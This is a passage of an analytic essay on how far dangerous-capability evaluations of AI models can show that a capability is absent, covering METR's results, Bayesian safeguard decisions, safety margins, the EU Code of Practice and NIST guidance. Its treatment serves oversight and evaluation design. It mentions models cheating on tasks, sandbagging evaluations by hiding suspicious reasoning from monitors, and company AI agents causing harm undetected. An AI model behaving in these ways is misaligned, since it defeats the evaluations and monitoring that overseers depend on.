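The new tasks may not stay hard for long. METR found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model's upper limit is 2.3 times its horizon, newer models' horizons would reach that limit in a little over four months at that rate. Making new tasks is slow by comparison. Having two people complete each of 30 new 50-hour tasks would require METR to pay for 3,000 hours of skilled work, and more if some attempts failed.

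Comparisons with humans are also becoming less useful for showing the limits of what models can do. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so an evaluator can't use these tasks to argue that models fall short of experts.

METR therefore also tested models on work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

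These failures are some evidence that models can't yet take over AI research, because that work requires choosing what is worth doing. They are much weaker evidence that models can't carry out cyberattacks, since an attacker can often check whether an exploit works and doesn't need a model with good philosophical judgement. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so an absence claim based on poor judgement may soon be outdated too.

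### Information that only the developer has

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it ran tests and also had OpenAI answer a new "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can't know everything about how the developer made it. For instance, METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and judged the model unlikely to be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But if a developer had trained a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning, such a review could miss sandbagging. The developer would know about that training, and would know whether it had a stronger version of the model or a better scaffold that the evaluator hadn't seen.

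In a later case, a developer's answer changed how METR interpreted a score. METR found that Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The model might have seen those tasks in training, so METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. METR concluded that the model was probably just very good at the optimisation problems that happened to be public, and that such a small number of tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

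A developer's assurance is stronger evidence if the developer would be unlikely to give it when it was false. Suppose METR thought there was a 20 percent chance that its results were misleading. Suppose also that the developer would always give reassuring answers if the results were sound, and would give them 30 percent of the time if the results were misleading, through ignorance or dishonesty. Reassuring answers would then lower the chance that the results were misleading from 20 percent to about 7 percent. If the developer would give the same answers either way, the chance would stay at 20 percent.

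METR removed details and specific wording about the checklist from its public report on GPT-5, so readers can't judge this well. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation online, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but outsiders still can't tell how probing the questions were or whether OpenAI backed its answers with evidence. Developers could publish the questions even when the answers have to stay confidential.

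METR now wants much more than answers to a checklist. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside AI companies and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. METR would also study whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it needs internal information that a developer can refuse to give.

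## How decisions should change when absence cannot be shown

A developer that can't show that its model lacks a dangerous capability still has to decide whether to add safeguards. The basic rule is to add them if

probability of the capability × harm the safeguards would avert > cost of the safeguards

Suppose safeguards cost €50 million and would prevent €1 billion of harm if the model had the capability. They are worth adding if the probability that the model has the capability is above 5 percent, which is the cost divided by the harm averted.

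For the developer that began with a 30 percent probability, a score of zero lowered that to 4 percent if the test's sensitivity was 90 percent, and to 18 percent if it was 50 percent. The safeguards are justified at 18 percent but not at 4 percent, and they stop being justified once the test's sensitivity exceeds about 88 percent. Two developers with the same model, initial beliefs and score of zero should therefore make opposite decisions if one used a much better test.

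The rule also shows how much a better test is worth. Suppose 30 of 100 such models have the capability. With the weaker test, the developer should put safeguards on all 100, which costs €5 billion. With the better test, it can put them on only the 27 models that the test catches, for €1.35 billion, and accept €3 billion of harm from the three it misses. This totals €4.35 billion, a saving of €6.5 million per model, so the better test is worth using if the extra elicitation costs less than that.

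These calculations include everyone's costs, but the developer pays for the safeguards and other people suffer most of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only a tenth as much as the total harm, the safeguards would cost half of what it stands to lose, so even an 18 percent probability wouldn't persuade it to add them. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers.

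### Gaps and delays in testing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how sensitivity depends on which tests evaluators have built. They place all dangers on one scale of severity. Each test can reveal that an AI model has reached a certain level, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test reveals. The estimate is a lower bound because the tests may have missed a higher level.

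Let r(u) be the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. If a model's true level is y and the capability threshold is y*, then

chance of missing that the model is past the threshold = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y

If the rate is constant, the exponent is the rate times the model's distance past the threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the rate is 0.5. The tests would then miss a model at level 10 about 8 percent of the time and a model at level 6 about 61 percent of the time. Tests are least reliable just past the threshold, where few of them apply.

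In one illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that there are fewer tests above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder ones. The chance of missing the crossing altogether then rises from just under 10 percent to 40 percent. With a prior of 30 percent, the probability that the model has the capability after a failed test would rise from about 3 to 15 percent, enough to reverse the decision about safeguards. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, the chance of missing the crossing is over 80 percent.

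Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests around the threshold and tests close to what current models can do. Evaluators who build only threshold tests can't see how fast models are approaching the threshold, and may be unprepared when one gets there. If they test only near current capabilities, their estimates fall further and further behind.

They also find that evaluators who start late have less time to build the same tests and know less about how quickly the danger is growing, so they are more likely to build the wrong ones. Competition can make this worse. If developers test well at first and then cut back to release models sooner, the estimates stay accurate for a while and become badly wrong only later, when people may already trust them.

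The numbers in the model are illustrative. Bova and colleagues say it is hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations, and real dangers don't fall neatly on one scale. They also leave estimating what AI systems can't do to future work, so a developer would have to supply its own prior to use their formula.

### Margins, early warnings and expiry dates

An early-warning threshold, set below the real one, helps compensate for tests that are weak at detecting models just past the real threshold. In the example with a constant rate of 0.5, suppose the developer acts as soon as any test shows danger at level 3 or above, instead of waiting for level 5. The chance of missing a model at level 6 falls from 61 to 22 percent. But models between levels 3 and 5, which are not yet past the real threshold, can also prompt the developer to act.

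A safety margin is the gap between the highest risk the developer would accept and the highest risk it can't rule out. From the 60 failed tasks, the developer calculated an upper bound of 15 percent on the model's success rate across the whole threat. If it would accept up to 20 percent, its margin is 5 percentage points.

The margin determines how long the result stays useful, because other people will keep improving the tools they use with the model. The 15 percent bound already allows for better elicitation to triple the odds of success in the covered scenarios. It would reach 20 percent if those odds rose by a further factor of 1.6. If better tools doubled the odds every six months, an invented rate, the bound would reach 20 percent in about four months. The developer should retest before then, or reduce the bound in the meantime by testing more of the neglected scenarios. In practice,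 a developer would have to estimate the doubling time from how much scaffolds have helped its earlier models.

While a model is still in training, it is better to retest it each time its training computation grows by a set factor than on fixed dates, because the developer might double the computation in a week. The factor has to be small enough that a model can't go from clearly safe to clearly dangerous between two tests.

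The developer can also treat the capability as present, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their 2025 models. This is sensible when safeguards are cheap, for instance because the developer has already built them for an earlier model. If adding them to the next model costs €5 million instead of €50 million, the break-even probability falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, and few tests are sensitive enough to show that the probability of the capability is lower than that. Further testing for the same capability then adds little, and the evaluators can move on to the next threshold.

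### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) includes several of these measures. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may comply in other ways. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

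Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that their model hasn't reached. They then have to decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that allows for under-elicitation, gains in capability after the assessment and people getting round the safeguards. They must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. This requirement could be the most useful, because it gives the margin an empirical basis. If outsiders have repeatedly achieved three times the odds of success that a developer measured on its earlier models, the developer should assume that they will do so again.

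The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, only that it should be "appropriate" for the risk. A developer could satisfy that wording with a margin of 1 point or 30. Signatories have set up a taskforce, which the European Commission's AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently, so a common standard may emerge there.

The rules on elicitation are more specific. In the Code's appendices, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario, to give the model tools like those it will have in use, and to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk of sandbagging. Evaluators should also have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. SecureBio had about 15 business days between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering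 its final report.

Before release, a signatory has to send the AI Office a report that justifies its decision, describes the safety margin and names the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. Critics found similar information missing from developers' public reports. The public may still not see it, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

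The Code also requires retesting. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training or inference compute. For their most capable models, they update the full report at least every six months, and sooner if the model gets new tools or more inference compute. But a signatory can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and the tools and resources available to it haven't changed. A developer might claim this exemption because the weights are the same, even though outsiders have written much better scaffolds. A separate rule should prevent this, because it requires an update when evaluation methods materially improve.

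The Code covers the argument that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than an old one. The developer must show that the new model scores no higher on either general or risk-specific benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must allow for uncertainty about the older model. If the older model later turns out not to be a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. People could be using the new model during that time, even though its only justification has failed.

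METR (2025) wrote an example of a policy that a developer could adopt under the Code. It includes trigger points, state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. As with the Code itself, the protection such a policy gives depends on the numbers the developer chooses.

### Advice from NIST and the international network

American guidance is voluntary and narrower. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by the end of March (announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers automated benchmarks and is mainly for technical staff who evaluate models.

 

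According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, NIST's draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, and not to generalise beyond what a benchmark covers. The advice against generalising would rule out a broad reading of most claims that a model lacks a capability. Standard errors don't work for a test with no successes.

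In its draft of AI 800-2, NIST suggests that high-stakes assessments may focus on "best- or worst-case behavior" instead of the average, and warns that the statistics may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which the model works. Researchers at Princeton University quote these points in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and want evaluators to measure these effects by rewording prompts, changing the environment and repeating runs. They tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that the same system often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions.

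Other bodies were still citing the January draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *Best Practice* document. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes nine countries and the EU. *Best Practice* recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment, which for a dangerous capability means the model's best performance.

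The network also advises evaluators to improve their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. The split is mainly meant to stop them from overstating a model's ability by tuning their methods to the test. As a starting point, the network suggests keeping 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final test. With 60 tasks, that leaves 12 to 18, and if the model fails them all, the upper bound is 15 to 22 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when all 60 count. But if the model fails all 60 even after evaluators tuned their methods on them, overstatement isn't a concern, and the developer can reasonably count all 60.

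The document is of limited use for claims that a capability is absent, because the network leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of AI agents, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. A developer could follow all the document's advice and still not know what 60 failed cyber tasks imply about a real attack. NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps. On 24 November, it asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

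### The objection that no developer could meet the standard

A developer could object that if tests can never prove a capability is absent, it will always have to add safeguards, however harmless its model is. CeSIA and *What Lies Beyond Perception* support the claim that tests can't prove absence, but they use it to warn about the limits of testing, not to argue for weaker rules. Barnett and Thiergart accept the harsh conclusion and would have regulators halt development if developers can't justify their assumptions.

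False alarms are expensive. With the test of 50 percent sensitivity, 85 of the 100 models fail, and 70 of those are harmless. Putting safeguards on all 85 costs €4.25 billion, of which €3.5 billion is spent on harmless models. The safeguards are still worthwhile because they avert €15 billion of harm from the other 15. But if they cost €200 million per model, perhaps because they also blocked a lot of useful medical research, the total would be €17 billion and the developer would do better without them. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. Bova and colleagues list the dismissal of early warnings as false positives among the barriers to good testing, but they assume in their model that false positives never happen, so it can't be used to work out how early an alarm should go off.

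But the objection overstates the decision rule, which requires only that the probability of the model having the capability be below 5 percent, much less than proof of absence. Nor does the developer have to show with 95 percent confidence that its test is sensitive enough, because the decision depends on the *average* chance of missing a capable model. Suppose every level of sensitivity seemed equally likely at first. If the test then catches all of five models known to be capable, its expected sensitivity is 86 percent, and a new model that fails the test has a 5.8 percent probability of being capable. If the test catches seven out of seven, its expected sensitivity is 89 percent and that probability falls to 4.5 percent, so the developer can do without the safeguards.

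The developer still has to find seven such models, and the calculation fails if the new model is sandbagging. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about models acting on their own than against claims about misuse.

Another reply, from Redwood Research and from Harding and Sharadin, is that a developer can limit its claim to a stated actor and budget. The Code seems consistent with this view, since it calls for signatories to match the *relevant* misuse actors, not every conceivable one.

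For the purpose of protecting models from theft, the Code's glossary defines a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. A developer could hire a similar team, give it the model without safeguards and see whether the team could carry out a serious attack on a realistic copy of a target. If this raised the sensitivity of the developer's testing from 50 to 90 percent, the €6.5 million saved per model would cover a €1 million exercise several times over.

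The resulting claim would be much narrower than "the model lacks the capability". It would not cover intelligence services, so the developer would need another way to keep the model from them, such as vetting customers and protecting the weights. It would also cover only one team, so the developer would have to state how many attackers it expects as well as how capable they are.
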